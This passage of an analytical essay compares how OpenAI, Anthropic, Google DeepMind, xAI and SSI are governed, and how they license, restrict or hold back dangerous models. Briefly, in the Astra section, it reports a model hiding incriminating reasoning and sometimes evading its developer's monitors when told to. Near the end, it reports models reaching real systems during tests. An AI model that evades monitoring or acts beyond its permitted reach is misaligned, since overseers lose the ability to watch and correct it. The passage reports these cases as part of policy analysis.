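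The founders and employees could probably win a vote to strip the trust of its powers when it needed them most. If Anthropic's trust-elected directors dismissed Dario Amodei and the staff reacted as OpenAI's did to Sam Altman's dismissal, the employees could vote with the founders against the trust instead of resigning. Many employees also own valuable stock, which would give them a financial reason to side with the founders in a dispute over delaying a product.

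The same rule could protect the trust from the founders. If the founders wanted to abolish the trust to license a model their safety staff considered dangerous, they would need the consent of those staff and their colleagues. Anthropic attracts many people who worry about AI, and some of them would refuse. The trust is therefore fairly secure if employees have lost confidence in the founders, but much less secure if employees still support them when they are wrong.

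Trustees who expect to lose a vote will probably avoid a confrontation, so the founders may never need to hold one. Anthropic could then truthfully report that nobody had ever overruled the trustees.

Mowshowitz also expects the founders to "largely run Anthropic indefinitely" through the Class F share. He is right that they will run it, but the Class F share elects only a minority of the board. The founders' daily influence comes mostly from their jobs as chief executive, president and heads of research, which a board majority could in principle take away.

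### Amazon and Google without votes

Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, so they can't elect directors or help investors outvote the founders. In that narrow sense, they don't control Anthropic. But the restriction makes little difference for now, because the Class F share would outvote them even if both companies could vote all their shares.

Once the founders leave and the Class F share is gone, Class A shareholders will elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The board will also split into three groups with three-year terms, according to KSL, which should slow any attempt to take over the company. Amazon and Google were due to own about 28% of Anthropic between them after the offering, so they would be powerful shareholders by then if their shares carried votes.

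Amazon could not vote its Class N shares, but they would generally become voting shares if it sold them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon's whole projected stake of 14.7% is in Class N, a single buyer of that stake would have about 18% of the general vote once the founders' share was gone, assuming that Google and the Public Benefit Fund kept their stakes. The trust would still elect most of the directors. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic at that point, although "run" is too strong because the trust has no authority over management. If the Class T share ever reached someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions.

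Amazon and Google have more influence as suppliers and distributors than they would as ordinary shareholders. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, put Anthropic's future compute and infrastructure leases at $417 billion. If Anthropic wanted to delay a model, Amazon could not vote against the delay, but it could offer less generous terms in the next contract.

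Amazon and Google can't order the board to release a particular model unless a contract gives them that right, and they would hurt themselves by damaging Anthropic. But the share structure doesn't reduce their commercial leverage. Even if the trustees replaced every director they elect, Anthropic would still have to pay for the computing it had already ordered.

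## Other developers' structures, and a comparison

OpenAI and Anthropic need customers to pay for their computing. Google DeepMind has a rich parent company, xAI has a founder with other businesses, and Safe Superintelligence has investors who agreed to wait. If only the need for revenue pulled developers away from their missions, the last three should find it easiest to hold a model back. None of them is known to have a controlling body like the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, though Google DeepMind's founders spent years trying to get one.

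### Google DeepMind's attempts at independence

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman sold DeepMind, their London laboratory, to Google in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Google agreed to set up an ethics board for the technology, but it never published the members' names.

The board may have had strong formal powers. Hodson (2019), writing in The Economist's magazine 1843, described an unpublished contract called the Ethics and Safety ReviewAgreement. By his account, it gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever the laboratory created it, and one of his sources said that all three founders were members. If so, Google would have owned the laboratory without controlling its most important product. OpenAI later publicly described its license to Microsoft in similar terms, but Microsoft was an outside partner, whereas Google owned DeepMind outright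 and funded it.

The founders wanted a more secure arrangement. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's managers had negotiated with Google for years over an independent legal structure and had proposed, among other ideas, a form that nonprofits use. They reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind told its staff in April 2021.

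DeepMind had little to bargain with. It lost about £477 million in 2019, and the Google group wrote off a £1.1 billion loan to it that year. OpenAI eventually became less dependent on Microsoft by finding other investors and cloud companies, but DeepMind couldn't look for another funder without its owner's permission.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain. The combined laboratory now builds the Gemini models for Google's products, and Google's cloud business sells the models to other companies. The councils that review Google DeepMind's models for safety consist of its own leaders and staff, so Google's executives can overrule them. The executives answer to the board of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation in which Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held about half the votes.

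Google can also change its public commitments without the consent of a trust, a nonprofit or a state attorney general. Its 2018 AI principles ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance, and it removed that pledge in February 2025. It isn't publicly known whether the agreement that Hodson described still has any force.

### Gemini and Apple

Google's best-known license is to Apple. On January 12, 2026, the two companies announced a multi-year agreement under which Apple would base its next generation of models, including those behind a new version of Siri, on Gemini. They said Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple's devices and its private cloud servers.

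If Apple runs Gemini-based models on its own equipment, as the companies described, it probably holds a copy of Gemini or of something derived from it, because the weights must be on the equipment that runs the model. That makes the deal closer to a license to the underlying technology than to a sale of access. If researchers found a way to make the model give instructions for sabotaging a water plant, Google could repair its own service within hours, but it would have to send Apple a fix and wait for Apple to apply it. Apple's privacy design would probably also keep Google from seeing who had used the flaw.

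The license fee can't matter much to Google. Mark Gurman, a journalist who covers Apple, reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year. Alphabet's revenue in 2025 was more than $400 billion, and in 2022 Google paid Apple about $20 billion to be the default search engine in Apple's browser. Google could have refused the license without endangering its research budget.

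Google had reasons besides revenue to agree, since the deal puts Gemini in front of a huge number of iPhone owners and denies that position to OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer with no need for licensing revenue may therefore license its models as readily as one that needs it. The joint announcement mentioned no term tied to AGI and no right for Google to suspend the license over safety, but the contract is private and may contain either.

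### xAI's change of legal form

Musk formed xAI in Nevada on March 9, 2023, according to *Filing History* (2023) on SilverFlume, the state's business portal. Peterson's *Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal*, in The Information, reported that he chose a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC. Its stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact" on society and the environment. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* explained that Nevada required a yearly outside assessment of how well the company was meeting this commitment, and a published report.

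That purpose is even broader than OpenAI's, and it doesn't mention AI. But a published report every year is a stricter requirement than Delaware's.

xAI gave up the status in May 2024, after about fourteen months, and made no announcement. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relies on CNBC's reading of state records, adds that the company had never filed its yearly reports. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, in an earlier case that he withdrew the following month, for abandoning its own public purpose. A year later, his lawyer Marc Toberoff was still describing xAI as "a public benefit corporation founded by Musk". Toberoff may simply not have known, which would mean that the change had escaped even people working closely with Musk.

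CNBC also noted that xAI began running dozens of gas turbines at its Memphis data center a month after the change, without the pollution controls that it and its supplier had promised. The timing suggests a link but doesn't prove much, because xAI had ignored its reporting duty as a benefit corporation and might have run the turbines anyway. xAI's history is better evidence that the status was weak, because the company could neglect its duties without any publicly known penalty and then drop them with a filing that almost nobody read.

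At his trial against OpenAI in April 2026, Musk testified that nobody who hopes to profit from AI should control it, because otherwise it might end up "killing us all" (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026). When OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, then asked whether operating for profit was a safety risk, Musk said it "creates some safety risk" and agreed that xAI had that risk too (Bloomberg, *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, 2026).

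Musk said in his defense that he objects to turning a charity into a business, not to companies that are businesses from the start. Local News Matters reported that when he was asked why he had never founded a nonprofit to build AGI, he replied that he had founded OpenAI and said, "Why would I create another one?" His distinction is consistent as a position on charity law, but it doesn't make xAI's models any safer, and it leaves out the fourteen months when xAI was legally a benefit corporation.

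### What the merger with SpaceX changed

SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026, and turned xAI's parent company into a limited liability company, according to SpaceX's draft prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The AI arm took the name SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). By October, Musk was suggesting another name (Lange, 2026, *Elon Musk Is Renaming SpaceX's AI Arm for the Third Time*).

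xAI no longer had a public-benefit duty when it merged with SpaceX, and Musk, who already controlled both companies, stayed in charge. But xAI's purpose is now one part of SpaceX's larger mission to make life multiplanetary, "understand the true nature of the universe" and extend consciousness to the stars. SpaceX states a goal of making AI "a force for human flourishing", but it is an ordinary Texas corporation, and its directors have no duty to balance that goal against profit.

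Elon Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes when it published its plans to go public, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). His Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board. Other shareholders can't outvote him on the remaining seats while he has more than half of all votes. The bylaws also require arbitration for some shareholder claims. Like Anthropic, SpaceX expected Nasdaq to treat it as a "controlled company", though its largest shareholder controls it rather than a trust.

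xAI's restraint depends almost entirely on what Musk decides in each case. If a cloud company offered SpaceX $4 billion a year for a model that can help people sabotage power grids, and Musk wanted to accept, the safety staff could appeal only to directors whom he can replace. No investor could force him to sell if he wanted to refuse.

SpaceX can afford to refuse. Its AI segment, which includes the social network X, lost $6.4 billion on $3.2 billion of revenue in 2025, but its satellite internet business earned an operating profit of $4.4 billion. The company can also make money from AI without licensing a model. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing, or $15 billion a year, nearly five times the AI segment's 2025 revenue. As with Google, though, having other income hasn't led SpaceX to sell less. It sells Grok, its main model, through consumer subscriptions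 and business products, and offers a government version called xAI Gov.

### Safe Superintelligence and the choice to sell nothing

Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, a month after Sutskever left OpenAI. They promised one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, and Sutskever said the company would do nothing else until it had built one. SSI called this approach "scale in peace", according to *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. For two years the company published no research, and its website held little more than a short mission statement and a page for job applicants.

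The plan avoids most of the pressures that licensing creates. A developer without customers has nobody waiting for its next model, no distributor with a contractual right to new releases, and no partner that loses revenue when tests take longer. It can abandon a dangerous line of research without breaking a sales contract, and its rivals' release dates matter less because it has no market share to lose.

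Investors take on the risk instead. SSI raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, with no revenue or product. For those investors to make ten times their money, SSI would have to be worth at least $320 billion, and it is hard to see how it could get there without selling something or finding a buyer for the whole company. Until then, they have to judge its progress from what Sutskever chooses to show them. SSI avoids constant pressure from customers, but Sutskever may need to impress investors again whenever the money runs low.

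SSI also has far less money than developers that sell products. It had raised $7 billion by August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), while SpaceX's capital spending on AI was $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026. Sutskever is betting that new ideas now matter more than scale, a large change from what he wrote in his 2017 emails. Even so, SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported that SSI arranged access to a new generation of Nvidia's AI hardware in July.

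The plan also faces a safety objection. A company that releases nothing before superintelligence gets no practice with weaker systems, and the public gets no warning of what is coming. Sutskever has moved toward this view, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview that he now placed more importance on deploying AI gradually and in advance.

By August 2026 there were signs that SSI was about to release a model. The investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that it planned to release its first that month. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, an SSI investor, said he had access to a model that would be the year's most important release. He didn't name the developer, but 机器之心 inferred from other clues that it was SSI.

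These hints don't establish that SSI has sold anything, so it is unclear whether the policy still holds. Releasing a model for free, or showing it to investors, would not break a promise not to sell. Charging for it would, unless the model was a safe superintelligence, and SSI would decide whether it was. OpenAI kept similar discretion in 2019 when it limited licensing to "pre-AGI" technology. But OpenAI launched its first commercial product 15 months after creating its for-profit company, while SSI went at least 26 months without one.

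### The five developers compared

Any company's board can overrule its executives, so the column on blocking a release counts only bodies that have an explicit power to block one and don't consist of the company's own managers.

| Developer | Stated mission | Legal form | Who appoints directors | Can anyone outside management block a release? | Partners' votes | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
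| OpenAI | AGI that benefits all of humanity | PBC under a nonprofit | The Foundation | Yes, the nonprofit's safety committee | Microsoft and Amazon hold shares, but can't appoint directors | The board, often with consent from the Foundation or California |
| Anthropic | Advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit | PBC | The trust elects most, the founders normally the rest | Not directly; the trust can replace directors | None for Amazon's and Google's special shares | Apparently the founders and employees together |
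| Google DeepMind | AI built responsibly to benefit humanity | Part of Google, an ordinary business | Alphabet's shareholders, mainly Page and Brin | None known | The Apple license isn't known to carry any | Google and Alphabet |
| xAI | Understanding the universe | LLC inside SpaceX, an ordinary corporation | Musk | None known | Ordinary shareholders vote, but Musk outvotes them | Musk, on anything shareholders decide |
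| Safe Superintelligence | Safe superintelligence | Private company, no known benefit status | Not public | None known | Not public | Not public |

Developers with an independent controlling body do not license their models less than those without one. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the most elaborate controls, sell their models through several cloud companies, and Google and xAI, which have no such controls, also sell widely. The one developer that chose to sell nothing has no known outside body that could hold it to that choice.

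The table supports a narrower claim slightly better, that an outside body can delay particular models. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee testified that the committee formally requested two delays. Google and xAI may also have delayed models, but management would have made the decision, and outsiders would be even less likely to hear about it.

Partners' votes seem to make little difference, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google get most of their influence from contracts.

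The developers differ most in how hard their legal structures are to change. xAI dropped its public-benefit status with a filing that went unnoticed for about a year. When OpenAI wanted to restructure, two attorneys general made it keep the nonprofit in control and accept conditions on safety. OpenAI began as a charity, so the state had a legal interest in its assets that it never had in xAI's. This protection was partial, since OpenAI still removed its profit cap and gave Microsoft rights to models made after AGI.

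Five cases can't show that any of these structures caused a developer to license more or less. Founders who worry about AI may choose both a stronger structure and a slower release schedule, in which case their caution, rather than the structure, would explain the slower releases. There is also more evidence about some developers than others. A trial revealed OpenAI's private messages and a public offering revealed Anthropic's share classes, but SSI has disclosed almost nothing, so "none known" in its row may only reflect the lack of disclosure.

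The five are also connected. Musk testified that he helped start OpenAI as a nonprofit partly so that companies like Google would not be the only ones controlling AI, and former OpenAI leaders later founded Anthropic, xAI and SSI. Each group had seen the earlier structures fail or frustrate someone, and designed its own in response.

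## Which models are sold, restricted or kept inside

Recent releases only partly fit OpenAI's 2019 plan to license its lesser systems and keep the most important one for itself. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 outside organizations access to its strongest model and withheld it from everyone else. In September OpenAI released for general sale a model it had placed in its highest danger category for hacking.

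### GPT-2 in stages

OpenAI first held back a model in February 2019, before it had a product to sell. GPT-2 could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing text, and OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published a small version with about a twelfth of the full model's weights, then released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, it shared the larger versions with a few university groups that studied possible misuse.

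In August, two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full model, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 to train. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The nine-month delay cost OpenAI no revenue. Developers still give a model to a small group first and widen access as they learn more. A delay still protects the public only until someone else builds an equivalent model. In 2019, though, OpenAI had no written rule about which capabilities would lead it to withhold a model.

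### From a capability test to a release decision

Developers now publish such rules in frontier safety policies, which link a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it needs before use or release.

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tests frontier models for three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Its staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. An internal advisory group reviews the scores and can ask for slower tests, such as those run by outside experts. It then judges whether the model has reached a threshold called High or a more serious one called Critical.

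OpenAI rates a model High for hacking if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal. OpenAI must also have safeguards for a Critical model during development, because the model could do serious damage before it is sold.

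The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and doesn't have to wait for the group. The board can reverse the decision. The developer can therefore still sell a model after a dangerous test result if the chief executive accepts the safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) set out similar processes, but they cover different dangers and have different decision-makers. In the table, "misaligned" models are those that pursue goals their developers did not intend.

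| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers measured | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a designated person | An "appropriate governance function" |
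| Is access for one partner a release? | Unclear, but the officer reviews major deployment contracts | Probably | Yes, but a small private release may skip the main capability assessment |
| Can a competitor's weaker safeguards justify going ahead? | Yes, with approval from the board and the trust if this is a major reason | Yes, within limits | Yes, as one factor |

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, the ability that led it to restrict a model in 2026. Google DeepMind does not name the people who decide. The critique *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the governance section "thin" and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

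None of the policies deals fully with a license to a single partner. Google DeepMind's comes closest, because it counts any release to an entity outside Google as an external deployment. The company may skip the main capability assessment for a small, private deployment if decision-makers, whom the policy does not name, accept the risk. Apple's license would presumably not qualify for this exemption, since that single contract allows the model to support features on a huge number of iPhones.

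OpenAI's rules cover changes to how it deploys an existing model, including releasing the weights, so giving the weights to a partner would probably require a review. But OpenAI also counts the partner's trustworthiness as a possible safeguard. That makes sense for a bank looking for flaws in its own software, but less for a cloud company that will resell the model to thousands of customers OpenAI doesn't know.

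Anthropic must publish regular risk reports on its "publicly deployed" models. It does not define that term, which might not cover a model licensed to only one cloud company. The Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, must check major deployment partnerships against the Responsible Scaling Policy, so such a contract would probably still get an internal review.

All three companies can also take their competitors' behavior into account. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must admit doing so, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and stay more careful than the other developer. The reasoning is fair, since withholding a model does little good when people can get the same help elsewhere, but the policy lets the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone.

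Laws in California, New York and the European Union now draw on these policies, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework. A developer with a $4 billion license at stake could easily pay that, and it can also rewrite the framework.

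### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. Willison (2026) described it as a general-purpose model similar to Claude Opus 4.6, with hacking skills that Anthropic thought the software industry needed time to prepare for. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, "including some in every major operating system and web browser". Quartz (2026) reported that the company rated it better than all but the most skilled human security researchers at finding and exploiting flaws.

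Attackers could use the same skill to break into systems. Anthropic expected other developers, including some who might be less careful, to build models with this skill before long. It therefore wanted the makers of important software to find and fix the flaws in their products first. It called this effort Project Glasswing.

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners: the cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. The launch partners were to use it for defensive security work, and Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the rest of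 the industry.

The model cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits, enough for 800 billion output tokens, and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Participants could use the model through Anthropic's API or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Because Anthropic sold access and kept the weights, it could still cut participants off.

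Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June 2, an average of about 200 each in eight weeks. The count is Anthropic's own, and finding a flaw protects users only once they install a repair. It is still good evidence that the danger was real, because an attacker with the same model could have looked for the same flaws. After working with the US government and others, Anthropic then extended access to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries.

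It is less clear how much say Anthropic's trustees had. Anthropic reports to them before it releases a model, but its description of the project does not mention them, and under its safety policy the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on deployment. On April 29, three weeks after the launch, Anthropic added regular briefings for the trustees to the policy. It also let them request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. The timing suggests a connection with Mythos, though Anthropic did not state one.

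The restriction was voluntary in that no threshold in Anthropic's policy required it. Anthropic also seems to have been able to afford it, since its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026 while it kept Mythos Preview off general sale. The model's high price suggests that it was expensive to run, so Anthropic might not have had enough chips to serve everyone who wanted it even without the restriction.

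### From a restricted model to a restricted version

Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview with Mythos 5, which was also limited to a small group of vetted partners. US export controls then made the model unavailable, giving the government a say in who could use it. Anthropic restored access for a set of US organizations once the government approved.

The current version is Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists can apply for it through verification programs, and it costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview. By default, customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to check for misuse.

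Everyone else can buy Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas. The safeguards make little difference to most customers. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards were triggered. Anthropic at first withheld the whole model but now restricts only some uses of it, which gives up far less revenue. But the public's protection now depends on how well the safeguards work, because anyone who bypasses them can use the full model.

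### OpenAI's sale of Critical models

OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out that the model had Critical hacking ability. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes stricter security requirements for the model and a pause on internal work with it that did not meet them. In early September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, its first for any model, and then released Astra.

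OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the rating. Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. When experts tried it on a well-protected web browser, it built an attack that escaped the browser and ran commands on the host computer.

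OpenAI could call such a model Critical and still sell it because the rating measures what the model can do without safeguards, whereas the decision to sell depends on the risk that remains with them. OpenAI added several safeguards:

- It trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In tests with prompts designed to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.
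- Separate software checks for attempted misuse, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts that it considers risky.
- Other monitors read the model's reasoning and actions, and stop it if it seems to be doing something unauthorized.
- Only selected testers could use the most advanced hacking abilities at first, followed by approved defenders in a program called Daybreak Blue.

By default, Astra helps with defensive work such as checking code for flaws but won't create working attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

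The refusals failed in 8.5% of those tests, so OpenAI relies on the other layers to catch what gets through. At least one of those layers, monitoring, has become weaker. On the day of the release, OpenAI said that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its visible reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

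On December 1, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, supported the Critical rating for Astra and for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Its report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, describes both models breaking into a simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had turned the safeguards off, so the result doesn't show how well OpenAI contains the danger.

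OpenAI also had trouble following its own policy. The 2025 framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified the necessary safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In mid-August it was still rewriting a document that mostly dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI restarted the paused training under new security rules and apparently released Astra before publishing a new framework.

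OpenAI took the danger seriously and its delays were real, but it wrote its standard for a Critical model while it had one nearly ready to sell. Developers set thresholds in advance to avoid writing such rules under commercial pressure. It is also disputed who was doing the assessments. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for them in July, and OpenAI's reply that the team still existed.

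By the autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic had much the same arrangement. Anyone can buy each company's strongest released model with its safeguards on, and vetted customers can get more of its dangerous abilities. Anthropic adopted this arrangement after a period of restricted access, while OpenAI adopted it within a month of its first public warning about Astra.

### Does restricted release favor the chosen partners?

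Restricted release is a strong safeguard against casual misuse. A criminal can't simply use a model that is open to only 50 organizations, and the developer can investigate each of them. Restricted release also gives software makers time to repair flaws before a comparably dangerous model is on general sale. They had nearly five months between the launch of Mythos Preview and the release of Astra.

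The objection to the limited release of Mythos Preview is that a developer with a public mission chose which companies would benefit. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all launch partners, are also Anthropic's investors, suppliers and distributors. JPMorganChase got the model before most other banks, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could use it to prepare security products before their smaller competitors could. Mythos Preview was also very good at ordinary programming, and Anthropic might have had trouble noticing if a partner's engineers used it to build a new product as well as to look for flaws.

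Much of this advantage came with a public benefit. Apple, Google and Microsoft make software that billions of people use, so letting them repair their products first protects more people than giving access to 50 companies chosen at random. Nvidia's customers are safer if its software has fewer security holes, whether or not Nvidia also gains from knowing the model early.

The benefit is less clear for organizations that use software but don't write it. A small water company can't fix its supplier's programs and may take months to install an update. It could be worse off for a while, because attackers often study an update to learn what it fixes, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. The $4 million for open-source groups looks modest at 4% of the maximum credits, even though many of the largest companies depend on software that volunteers maintain.

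Anthropic has since answered part of the objection by expanding the program, lowering the price and letting security teams apply. An application process is fairer than a list of invited companies if rejected applicants can find out why. The private advantage would be much more troubling if the same few companies had kept exclusive access for years, or if Anthropic had charged them to keep competitors out. Nothing published about Glasswing suggests that either happened. On the evidence so far, Anthropic was right to restrict Mythos Preview at first, but it shouldn't have chosen the first users alone.

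### Models that stay inside

OpenAI provides the best recent example of a developer keeping its strongest system to itself. On October 6, 2026, it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* adds that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, usually from a single prompt. OpenAI published the results for free, but mathematicians outside the company could not use the model.

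A company may keep a model inside because it is dangerous, unfinished or too expensive to serve to customers, or because it is more valuable as a research tool than as a product. Outsiders usually can't tell which reason applies. Microsoft may also be able to use models that OpenAI keeps inside, since it gained rights to internal models in 2025.

Developers' safety policies set very different rules for internal models. Google DeepMind's framework requires the company to secure the weights of any model that could help with weapons or hacking, but it requires protections against misuse only before an external release. If Anthropic decides that an internal model poses much greater risks of sabotage or runaway automated research than any model it has already analyzed publicly, its policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days. Especially strong hacking ability would not trigger this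 requirement by itself.

OpenAI tightened its internal rules after the Hugging Face break-in that it disclosed in July. In August, it required monitoring whenever anyone used Astra with software tools. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the cost of running the model. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm was false, they were expected to pause the work.

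In November OpenAI announced further rules for research, internal use and outside release, summarized in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). It now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection. If a model reaches the internet anyway, its work stops automatically, and staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

A developer can't avoid all risk by refusing to sell a model. The Hugging Face break-in involved an unreleased model, and Anthropic later found that its own models had also entered real systems during tests. Withholding a model prevents customers from misusing it, but the developer's staff can still use it to build a stronger one unless the developer pauses development.

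### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic used to promise that it would stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, a commitment it made in its first safety policy in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, regardless of what its competitors did.

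On February 24, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a new version without that commitment. It now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations alone. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

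Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If it paused while the others continued, the least careful of them would set the pace and Anthropic could no longer do research on the strongest models, which might leave the world less safe than if it had kept going. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, so it dropped the commitment before ever having to pause under it.

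Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it would come with automated research dramatically accelerating AI progress.

If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, has strong safety measures, Anthropic will wait until its own are at least as good.

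Neither promise applies if several developers are close together and one of them is careless. That is probably the most likely situation, and the one in which a pause would be most expensive. In April, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to its managers.

In exchange, Anthropic now publishes more about its risks. It must issue a risk report every three to six months, show the unredacted version to at least 200 employees and commission a yearly outside check of whether it has followed its procedures. If Anthropic's main reason for going ahead with a risky model is that other developers' models are just as dangerous, its board and its trust must both approve the report. This is one of the few places where the trustees have a direct say over a model, but the board can change the policy after consulting them, as it did in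 February.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* called the pause a core commitment. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many people who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word, and that some no longer trusted any laboratory's safety commitments. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, so it did not break a contract. However, people had relied on the promise in deciding to work for Anthropic or defend it in public, and a promise to pause gives little assurance if the company can withdraw it when a pause looks expensive.

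The strongest public response came nine months later, when the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It was released on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cite the dropped pause commitment. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

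The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they are unlikely to have agreed on what Anthropic should do instead. Their statement also does not settle whether Anthropic is less safe than its competitors, which may also depend on what other developers do. But the accusation of racing is hard to dismiss, since Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that its core business plan is to use AI to improve AI.

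### A wait before the next model

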